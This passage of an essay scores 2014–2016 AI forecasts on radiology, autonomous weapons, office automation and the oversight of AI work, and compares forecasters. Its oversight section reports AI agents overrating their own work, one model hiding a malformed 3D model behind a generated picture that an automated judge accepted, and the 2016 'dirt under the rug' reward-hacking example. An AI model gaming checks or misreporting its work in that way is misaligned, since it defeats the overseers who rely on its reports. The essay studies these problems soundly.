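Human supervision has disappeared more completely from driverless taxis than from most other uses of AI. In 2015 and 2016, researchers also made claims about the supervision of AI systems during use in three other fields. Geoffrey Hinton forecast that AI would soon outdo radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The signatories of an open letter warned of weapons that choose their own targets. Two other groups of researchers considered what would happen to office jobs and to the people who check a machine's work.

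### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton told a Toronto conference on the business of machine learning in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", comparing a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, then adding that "it might be ten years", which later accounts often leave out. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there and has posted the video, found the argument compelling and remembers no objection from the two other AI pioneers on stage.

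Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice implies a second prediction, that hospitals would soon need few new radiologists. In the United States, radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a doctor who began in 2016 would have finished in 2021, when the shorter of Hinton's two periods ended.

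Whether Hinton's prediction about images holds depends on which images are considered. In the online question *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, someone collecting his forecasts turned the ten-year version into a strict test, under which deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. A looser test would require only that AI match radiologists on some particular kind of image.

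| Claim | By November 2021 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads some kinds of image as well as radiologists do | Right, medium confidence | Right, high confidence |
| AI reads the full range of images better than radiologists | Too early, high confidence | Too early, medium confidence |
| Hospitals need few new radiologists | Too early, high confidence | Too early, high confidence |

#### Reading the images

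Gans, drawing on an essay by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology programs in 2025 looked for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a CT scan of the lungs. A radiologist who wanted help with even a modest part of a day's work would have had to switch between dozens of programs and know what each one was for. The programs did well where developers had plenty of clean examples, but for many conditions too few exist. AI therefore remained narrow, as was typical in 2016, for longer in radiology than in work with text. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since 2025, which is why the verdict for 2026 has only medium confidence in the table.

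The best trial evidence comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software gave each set of X-rays a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones, whereas two radiologists normally read every case. In results from 2025, this method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence that the software sorted images well, but a radiologist still looked at every case, so the trial did not test whether the software could work alone.

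The AI100 panel had predicted something very similar two months before Hinton spoke. It wrote that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology", but that image "triage" and second-level checking would probably make medical imaging faster and cheaper. The triage forecast was right (high confidence), while the one about full automation is still open but looks likely to hold. The panel's reasoning was also good. It pointed out that the hard part is judging whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, which is subject to strict rules, and that a doctor doesn't need a program to tell a liver from a kidney. If a radiologist has to look at the image anyway, a hospital has less reason to buy the software.

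#### The jobs

Gans reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. He puts average income at $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, puts average pay in the same year at $571,000. Neither figure suggests a profession in decline. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and now has over 400, who work with more than 250 AI models.

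One reason is that diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time. They spend the rest overseeing scans, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, and teaching. Even if AI did all the diagnosis, the same workload would still require about two thirds as many radiologists. A 50% rise in demand would then cancel that reduction, since 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

Hinton has since conceded part of this, telling the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). In a later summary of his views, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he puts his error at about a factor of three. That moves the five-year forecast to around 2031, a time ratio of about 0.33, and brings him close to the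 AI100 panel's view. His clarification is fair for the prediction, but advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if AI can take over most of the job, so his original statement covered more than image analysis.

Gans also thinks radiologists' survival should make us more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere, because they seemed to be in exactly the kind of job that AI would take first. This goes too far, because radiologists have protections that an illustrator who sells pictures online, for example, does not. The law requires a licensed doctor, and much of a radiologist's job involves dealing with people.

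### Weapons that choose their own targets

AI researchers announced the second open letter of 2015, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), at a conference on 28 July. It called for a ban and made a forecast about autonomous weapons, which it defined as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The signatories thought deployment would be feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades". The forecast runs until July 2025 if that phrase means less than one decade, or until July 2035 if it means less than two.

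Their definition excluded cruise missiles, and also remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". Many weapons fall between those drones and full autonomy, so a scorer has to decide which human decisions matter.

| What the person does | What the machine does | Autonomous under the letter's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the drone and fires | Sends back pictures | No |
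| Approves or rejects each target | Proposes targets | No |
| Marks a target on a screen | Follows the target and hits it | No |
| Sets an area and a type of target | Finds a target and attacks it | Yes |

Under the standard in the last row, autonomous weapons had existed for years by 2015, so the forecast would describe something that already existed. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects, without a person choosing the particular radar. A fairer test is the signatories' own example, armed quadcopters that "search for and eliminate people meeting certain pre-defined criteria".

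A weapon close to that description was in use within five years. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives, during fighting in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had selected and killed a person by itself, and the manufacturer said an operator has to authorise each attack.

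The war in Ukraine gave armies a reason to automate the final part of an attack, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. By 2024 some drones there could lock on to a vehicle that the operator had marked and steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. This belongs in the third row of the table, but the technical step from there to drones that find their own targets is small, because software that can keep recognising a tank as it moves can also be set to look for one.

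The forecast about feasibility was therefore right (high confidence). A claim that autonomous weapons would be used against people without human approval would be harder to score, since the Libyan case is disputed and the operators in Ukraine chose the targets. The signatories also wrote that autonomous weapons would become cheap and widespread, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". That claim is still open because they gave no date and said it depended on a major power pushing ahead. Cheap armed drones have spread, but people have flown most of them by remote control, and the letter did not cover remotely piloted drones.

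#### Approval in twenty seconds

A person who approves every strike may have little influence over the strikes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected fighters. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack. The Israeli military replied that the program was only a database for comparing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

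If the officers were right, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. The weapon is still not autonomous under the letter's definition, because someone intervenes before each attack. But the signatories asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and an officer seems unlikely to learn anything in 20 seconds that would show the program was wrong. US rules have a similar difficulty. Since 2012 a Defense Department directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or specify how much judgement is appropriate.

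### Office work: tasks before jobs

The AI100 panel expected that AI would "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term", and would also create new kinds of jobs. It gave the example of lawyers, whose work was mostly safe although software had already taken over parts of what first-year lawyers did. But it thought AI was poised to replace people in some jobs, such as driving taxis and trucks.

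*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim on work that people do entirely by computer. It uses 240 projects, such as animations, product designs and architectural plans, most of which freelancers had completed for paying clients. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

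| Results published | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives about 21% for the next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the mid-2026 results.

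Some of the increase comes from fairer testing. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the testers had extended the time and added software, so better models probably account for most of the rise.

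At a rate of 41.3%, a client would still reject nearly three projects in five. Somebody has to find out which ones, because the testers found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Failed attempts also cost money. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so at its success rate of 15.8% each acceptable result could cost as much as $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), not counting the cost of checking it. Most projects stayed below the limit, so the true figure was lower, but these costs are a reason a company might keep paying freelancers for a while after AI can do some of their work.

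The index also leaves out work that is hard to automate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed physical labour or conversation with other people, or whose results would appear only later. Brand and Burnham argue that even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs, because employees spend much of their time working out what a client or manager wants. They expect people to do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

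The AI100 claim was right if "near term" means five years (high confidence) or ten (medium confidence). In the first half of 2026, companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. The count could be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it misses companies that quietly stop hiring.

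When AI takes over a task rather than a whole job, employees are better protected than freelancers. An employed designer who loses one task still has others to do, but a freelancer sells each project separately, and a client who accepts the AI's version has no reason to hire the freelancer.

The panel's bolder, longer-term forecast was that AI was "highly unlikely" to replace all human jobs within a single generation. That period runs to the 2040s, so the forecast can't be judged yet.

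### When people can't check everything

Six researchers, most of them at Google or OpenAI, listed five practical safety problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016). One of these, called "scalable oversight", was the shortage of human attention. Their example was a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its rewards in training would depend on how happy someone would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that after every practice run, so engineers would use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the dirt under a rug would then get the full reward.

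"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested using the "limited oversight budget" more efficiently. A person might inspect a small sample of the runs thoroughly, while the system learned which easily checked signals predicted the results of those inspections and relied on those signals for the other runs.

Most of this concerned supervision in training, but Amodei and colleagues saw a similar problem with checking a system's actions before it takes them, because it might act too often or too fast for people to keep up. They also expected the problems on their list to become "increasingly important" as systems became more autonomous. They gave no date or amount, so a scorer can check only whether the problems became more important.

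The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that Dario Amodei now runs. Its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its new code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A stock-market filing put the share at over 90% for September (TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026)). Engineers now mostly direct and review the work. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the company put the figure at more than 45 times (金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026)).

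Suppose that in 2024 an engineer could read all of colleagues' new code in one hour a day. With eight times as much code, reading it as carefully would take eight hours, a full working day. With 45 times as much, an engineer who spent the whole day reading could cover only about 18% of it. The one hour is an assumption, and Anthropic itself warns that lines of code exaggerate productivity. But even with somewhat different numbers, people at the company can't be reading all of the code as carefully as they did two years ago.

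In June, Anthropic wrote that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't keep up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that review already had. Given how much more code there was by September, The Next Web's version is probably closer to the truth now. The 2016 forecast was right. Confidence in that judgment is high for software and lower for other work.

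#### Cheap checks

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of the idea that cheaper signals could replace human inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the files a model produced and decides whether a client would accept them. The team adjusted the judge until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, then tried it on two newer ones.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
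|---|---|---|
| Older models used for adjustment | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparisons, but it accepted two to three times as much work as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and provide a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to notice this. Hidden flaws like this were a bigger problem with newer models, whose work looks better at first glance.

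Researchers have proposed other ways for people to oversee more AI work, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. It also reported no known research on how people could oversee very large amounts of AI output, such as the code and experiments of an automated laboratory. Companies do use AI to review AI's work, but tested methods are lacking.

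### Skill and responsibility

It may seem that people should stop checking a machine once it does the job better than they do. Hinton's advice assumed something like this. But the value of a check depends on other things. Suppose the machine makes an error in a share e of cases, a person would catch a share q of those errors, and each uncaught error costs L. A check that costs k per case is worthwhile whenever

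k < e × q × L

In an invented example, a program misses one cancer in every 1,000 scans, a radiologist would notice half of those misses, and each missed cancer costs $500,000. It is then worth paying up to $250 for a radiologist to look at each scan. This can be true even if the radiologist alone would miss more cancers than the program, as long as they miss different ones. For changes to a minor web page, if one in 100 has an error, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error costs $200, the check is worth only $1, which buys less than a minute of an engineer's time.

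Another reason to keep a person involved is that somebody has to answer for the decision when a patient sues over a missed tumour. Gans reports that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty program can repeat the same mistake on many patients, whereas a radiologist's mistake harms one. US rules add further delay by requiring a company to get a new approval when it retrains an approved program. Better image reading won't by itself remove these obstacles.

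A legal duty to check an AI's results doesn't ensure that people check them well. Knowable Magazine describes radiologists who are trying to learn when to trust AI, because doctors can rely on it too much or dismiss it too easily. Both mistakes are easier to make when a disease is rare. Suppose that five people in 1,000 have a disease, and a program flags 90% of them but also 10% of the healthy people. About 99 of its 104 or so alarms are false, so a busy doctor may come to ignore them. Each of the roughly 896 people it doesn't flag has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being ill, so a careful second look almost never finds anything. Drivers of partly automated cars stop watching the road for much the same reason.

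In software, machines have begun to do some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it goes in. When the company ran the reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer adds to what human review catches. The result is weaker evidence of how well Claude checks code that Claude wrote, because a model may miss the same problems when reviewing code as it did when writing it.

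The Swedish breast-screening trial kept the first radiologist but replaced the second with software for most women. Mathematicians have gone further and accept proofs that only a computer has checked, because a proof with a wrong step fails the check. Few other jobs can be checked both easily and reliably.

People have kept more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent up to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. That division may be shifting. By September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, although its staff still answer for the results (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of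 its AI R&D work*).

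## Which kinds of sources did better

The forecasts about general-purpose AI, machine goals, cars, hospitals, weapons and office work came from very different people. The table sorts the main ones from 2014–2016 by source. As before, "too early" and "too late" describe the claim, not the event. The table counts each forecast once, using its most reasonable reading.

| Speakers | Forecasts | Right | Too early | Too late | Open, vague or disputed |
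|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers | 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| AI100 panel | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Individual academics and other researchers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Company leaders | 10 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Philosophers and other outsiders | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Journalists | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecasting crowds | 14 | 5 | – | – | 9, on which the crowd started out wrong and improved |

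Some people could go in two rows. Hinton, LeCun and Brooks count here as researchers, although Hinton and LeCun worked for companies and Brooks had founded one. The signatories of the weapons letter are in the same row. Ng and Musk count as company leaders. The White House council doesn't fit well in any row and is grouped with the outsiders. The 13 forecasts by surveyed researchers consist of the forecasts for ten tasks in the 2016 survey and three sets of dates for human-level or superhuman AI, including the set Müller and Bostrom collected. Another scorer would move a few entries, but probably not enough to change the pattern.

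Seven of the company leaders' ten forecasts were too early, and none was too late. Six of the seven were about cars, and the other was Musk's comment that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Musk's hopes for cars and his fears about AI in general both assumed that the technology would advance faster than it did.

Surveyed researchers expected too little progress in text and mathematics and too much in robotics. The AI100 panel had the most claims judged right, but several of them were fairly safe. For example, Uber and Google were already working on driverless taxis when the panel wrote that ride-hailing would push self-driving cars forward. The panel's riskier and more important assumption, that each application of AI would still need its own system, was wrong.

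### Different speakers on the same question

The rows cover different topics, so it is fairer to compare speakers one topic at a time. On self-driving cars, the people with a product to launch did worst. In December 2015, Musk said the cars were two years away, while the Metaculus crowd gave much the same event a 35% chance. Ford and Lyft said five years in 2016. Steven Shladover of Berkeley thought a car able to drive anywhere was almost sixty years off. His forecast is still open, but it looks far better than Musk's.

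People who worked in the industry could still forecast well. Chris Urmson was running Google's car project when he correctly said that driverless cars would reach easy places long before hard ones. Brad Templeton, who in 2013 gave a nearly correct date for London, had advised the same project. But a year before his remark about easy places, Urmson had done badly when he gave a date by which his son would not need a licence. He did better when he was explaining the problem than when he was describing his team's ambition.

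The AI100 panel and Hinton made predictions about radiology two months apart, and the panel's was more accurate. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did better on how general AI would become. They wrote in 2015 that learning without labels would become far more important, while the panel and the White House council expected AI to remain a collection of specialised systems. Hinton was right about how neural networks would learn, which was the subject of his own research, but wrong about how many radiologists hospitals would need. That number depended just as much on insurers, the law and how radiologists spend their day, and he had no special knowledge of those.

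### Experts against everyone else

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent about twenty years on the best-known study of expert forecasting, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probability of future events, and collected more than 82,000 estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. On average, the experts did hardly better than someone who gave each answer the same chance. Well-read people from other fields did about as well as the specialists. The experts whom the media quoted most tended to be more overconfident than the rest.

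That last finding fits Musk and Hinton, but it can't be tested on the claims above, since many of them were remembered long enough to be scored because the people who made them were famous.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which teams forecast hundreds of world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and named the top 2% "superforecasters". The superforecasters kept forecasting well in later years, which luck alone would not explain. The team beat the organisers' control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

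Some people are reliably better than others at forecasting, at least when they get quick and clear feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls it an open problem whether the methods behind such results also work for questions with long horizons. Most of the claims from 2014–2016 had horizons of five years or more.

Experts are particularly bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) listed the conditions under which psychologists have found that experts perform well, such as repetitive tasks, problems that can be broken into parts and, above all, fast feedback. Predicting the date of human-level AI meets almost none of these conditions, since the task is unique and forecasters may not live to find out whether they were right.

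They then examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, 62 from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of the range if someone gave one, or the date by which they thought such AI was 50% likely.

Experts and non-experts gave almost the same spread of answers. Of the 62 experts, 21 expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their timeframes were much like those of the other predictions. A forecast of about twenty years is convenient for the forecaster because it is near enough to make the work sound important but can't be checked soon.

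The data gave little support to another popular theory, which holds that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the life expectancy of 55 forecasters, and only 12 had predicted a date within five years of their expected death.

The study does not show that experts were as inaccurate as amateurs. Human-level AI had not arrived, so nobody could know which of the unexpired dates were accurate, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted that the experts might prove closer. But the experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so most of them must be badly wrong whatever happens.

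### Forecasters on recent AI progress

Since 2021, researchers have run contests on AI questions with firm deadlines, which let them compare AI specialists directly with practised forecasters. In the first well-known contest, in August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores that AI would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13%, and AI reached 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and AI reached 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected in making image recognition resistant to deliberately altered pictures.

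*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by the second year, machine-learning researchers' probabilities matched events more closely than before, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions they forecast had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had given to the results AI achieved. QuALITY, in the third row, tests understanding of long texts.

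| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off every time. For the olympiad result, the superforecasters' Brier score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both very poor on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

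Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate questions help explain why. The superforecasters' median guess for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the climate experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

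In both fields, the specialists expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did. Because AI advanced quickly and hydrogen did not, this optimism helped the specialists' AI forecasts and hurt their hydrogen forecasts. The AI experts' better scores may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field, as well as knowledge of AI. This is only a suspicion, because different experts answered the two sets of questions and there are only six results.

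Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that continues the current trend. They did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical participant's answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so that accuracy doesn't show who is right about the larger risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Neither group changed the other's mind much, even after four months of discussion with rewards for good arguments.

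#### Optimists and later panels

People who expect fast progress might forecast best when progress is fast, and a survey by a group called AI Digest gives some idea of whether they do. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers forecast how AI would do that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, decades earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected.

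Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that median forecasts were very accurate on some tests, such as the mathematics test FrontierMath, where forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on one programming test (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on one computer security test (62% against 82%). Their biggest miss was on the combined earnings of three leading AI companies, which they expected to reach a rate of $16 billion a year but which reached $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

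Experts surveyed at the end of 2025 were again too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader objected that the jump was smaller than it looked, because the set had only 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five solutions added only two to the total. AI still reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

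The difference between the two groups has since narrowed, and on some questions it has reversed. In spring 2026 the same institute, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Over nine months, both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. Good forecasters are supposed to revise their estimates, though the superforecasters had more to revise because they started lower.

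Crowds on prediction markets do well on average. *The knowability of the future* looked at about one million resolved contracts on four markets, with horizons from hours to years, and found the prices highly calibrated. However, EconoTimes' account of the study, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), mentions systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas. The Metaculus question about cars closed within about two years, so it is more like these contracts than like a forecast for 2030.

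AI systems now compete with human experts as a source of forecasts. They probably match superforecasters on one standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If they do as well on questions about AI itself, anyone could ask them for a forecast and score it later, without waiting for an expert to be quoted.

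### A number from Business Insider

The 2016 AI100 report criticized "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press", and its panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. However, the report relied on the popular press for its claims about the arrival of self-driving cars.

In June 2016, Business Insider ran the headline "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020". The figure came from the company's own market-research service, which used a broad definition of "self-driving" that included cars whose drivers had to keep watching the road.

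Three months later, the AI100 panel's pages on transport cited the article for the prediction that self-driving cars would be "widely adopted by 2020", but left out its definition and its figure of ten million. Ten million would have been less than 1% of the world's cars, which is hardly wide adoption. In the summary at the front of AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), the panel also dropped the date and wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace".

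The panel may well have had other grounds for "soon", since several of its members worked on robots. But it had its own experts on the question and did not need a market-research headline. It seems to have been more sceptical of newspapers when they predicted danger than when they predicted progress.

Headlines can also misrepresent what panels write. The first of the 12 main points in AI100's November 2026 report is that scaling, the use of ever more computing power and data, drove the advances of the past five years but is running into limits, so developers are turning to models that spend longer reasoning. The Next Web's headline was "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road", which would lead someone who read only the headline to expect a slowdown. But the last point, in Smith's list, is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did,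 if the pace continues. Constantin was fairer in the article itself, quoting near the top the panel's warning that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

Studies of press coverage mostly measure its tone and choice of sources, not its accuracy. Fast and Horvitz's count of optimistic and pessimistic articles does little to show whether the press got the timing right, because a hopeful article about driverless cars and a fearful one about lost driving jobs both assume that the cars are coming.

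*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, plans or announcements. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. If British coverage was typical, readers heard most from industry, the group whose predicted dates were least accurate.

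### AI100 in 2016, 2021 and 2026

AI100 is the only body from the period that has revisited its own forecasts on a fixed schedule. In 2021 its second panel, chaired by Michael Littman of Brown University, added notes to the 2016 text. The original wording is still there, and readers can switch the notes off. This is a good way to treat old forecasts because the later panel can comment on them but can't quietly improve them. It also means the original forecasters don't assess their own work, although both panels worked for the same programme.

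In a talk on 18 November 2026, Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the third panel, reviewed the 2021 panel's predictions in turn and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go (Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*, 2026). This miss is harder to excuse than the one in 2016, because the first panel wrote before the transformer existed, while the second reported more than a year after GPT-3 came out.

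The first and third reports differ strikingly in tone. The 2016 overview begins by calling the "frightening, futurist portrayals" of AI in films and novels fictional, and says a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. The 2026 panel wrote that risks once seen as "pure science fiction" are now emerging. It also named mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields people had thought were beyond AI's reach, and called military AI a transformative force in active conflicts. A reader in 2016 would have expected AI to remain much less capable and less risky than it has become, though the two reports don't flatly contradict each other, since no race of robots has appeared.

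The third panel remarked that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be. The contests of 2021 and 2022 are consistent with this. The remark also applies to AI100 itself, which missed the main development twice despite having good members, plenty of time and no product to sell.

The report's new forecasts should be checked in the same way, which should be easy to do in 2031. According to Constantin, the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, because good new data are running short and the largest models cost too much to train. The report's warning about being out of date was borne out sooner. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days after the report came out on 10 November.

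### Ten right calls may be one

A ranking of speakers based on 69 forecasts is less reliable than it looks, partly because of how the forecasts were collected. The AI100 panel's forecasts were found by going through its report, so they include unremarkable ones that proved correct. The company leaders' forecasts come mostly from remarks that became famous, several of them because they were so wrong. Ford's engineers no doubt made hundreds of sober and accurate forecasts in internal documents, but none of them is in the table. This difference in collection must explain some of the gap between the panel's row and the company leaders' row.

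The other difficulty is that many of the outcomes have the same cause. Suppose that n forecasts each have the same variance σ² in their results, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent forecasts would give σ² divided by their number, so the n linked forecasts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.8. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 1.1.

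Nobody can measure ρ for these claims, but it must be high for some groups of them. The six car forecasts by company leaders all failed because rare events on the road were harder to handle than the leaders had thought, and because proving safety took so many miles. These failures are closer to one shared mistake than to six separate ones. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all depended on the same language models getting better.

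Even more of the judgements in the table depend on whether scaling kept working, which nobody could have known for certain in 2016. If making language models larger had stopped helping in 2019, the AI100 panel's view that applications would stay specialised would probably count as right. The White House council's doubts about general AI would look wise, and so would the researchers who gave the Putnam competition a 5% chance. There would be less evidence for the remark by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton about learning without labels.

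More independent evidence will take time. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

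## Which kinds of reasoning did better

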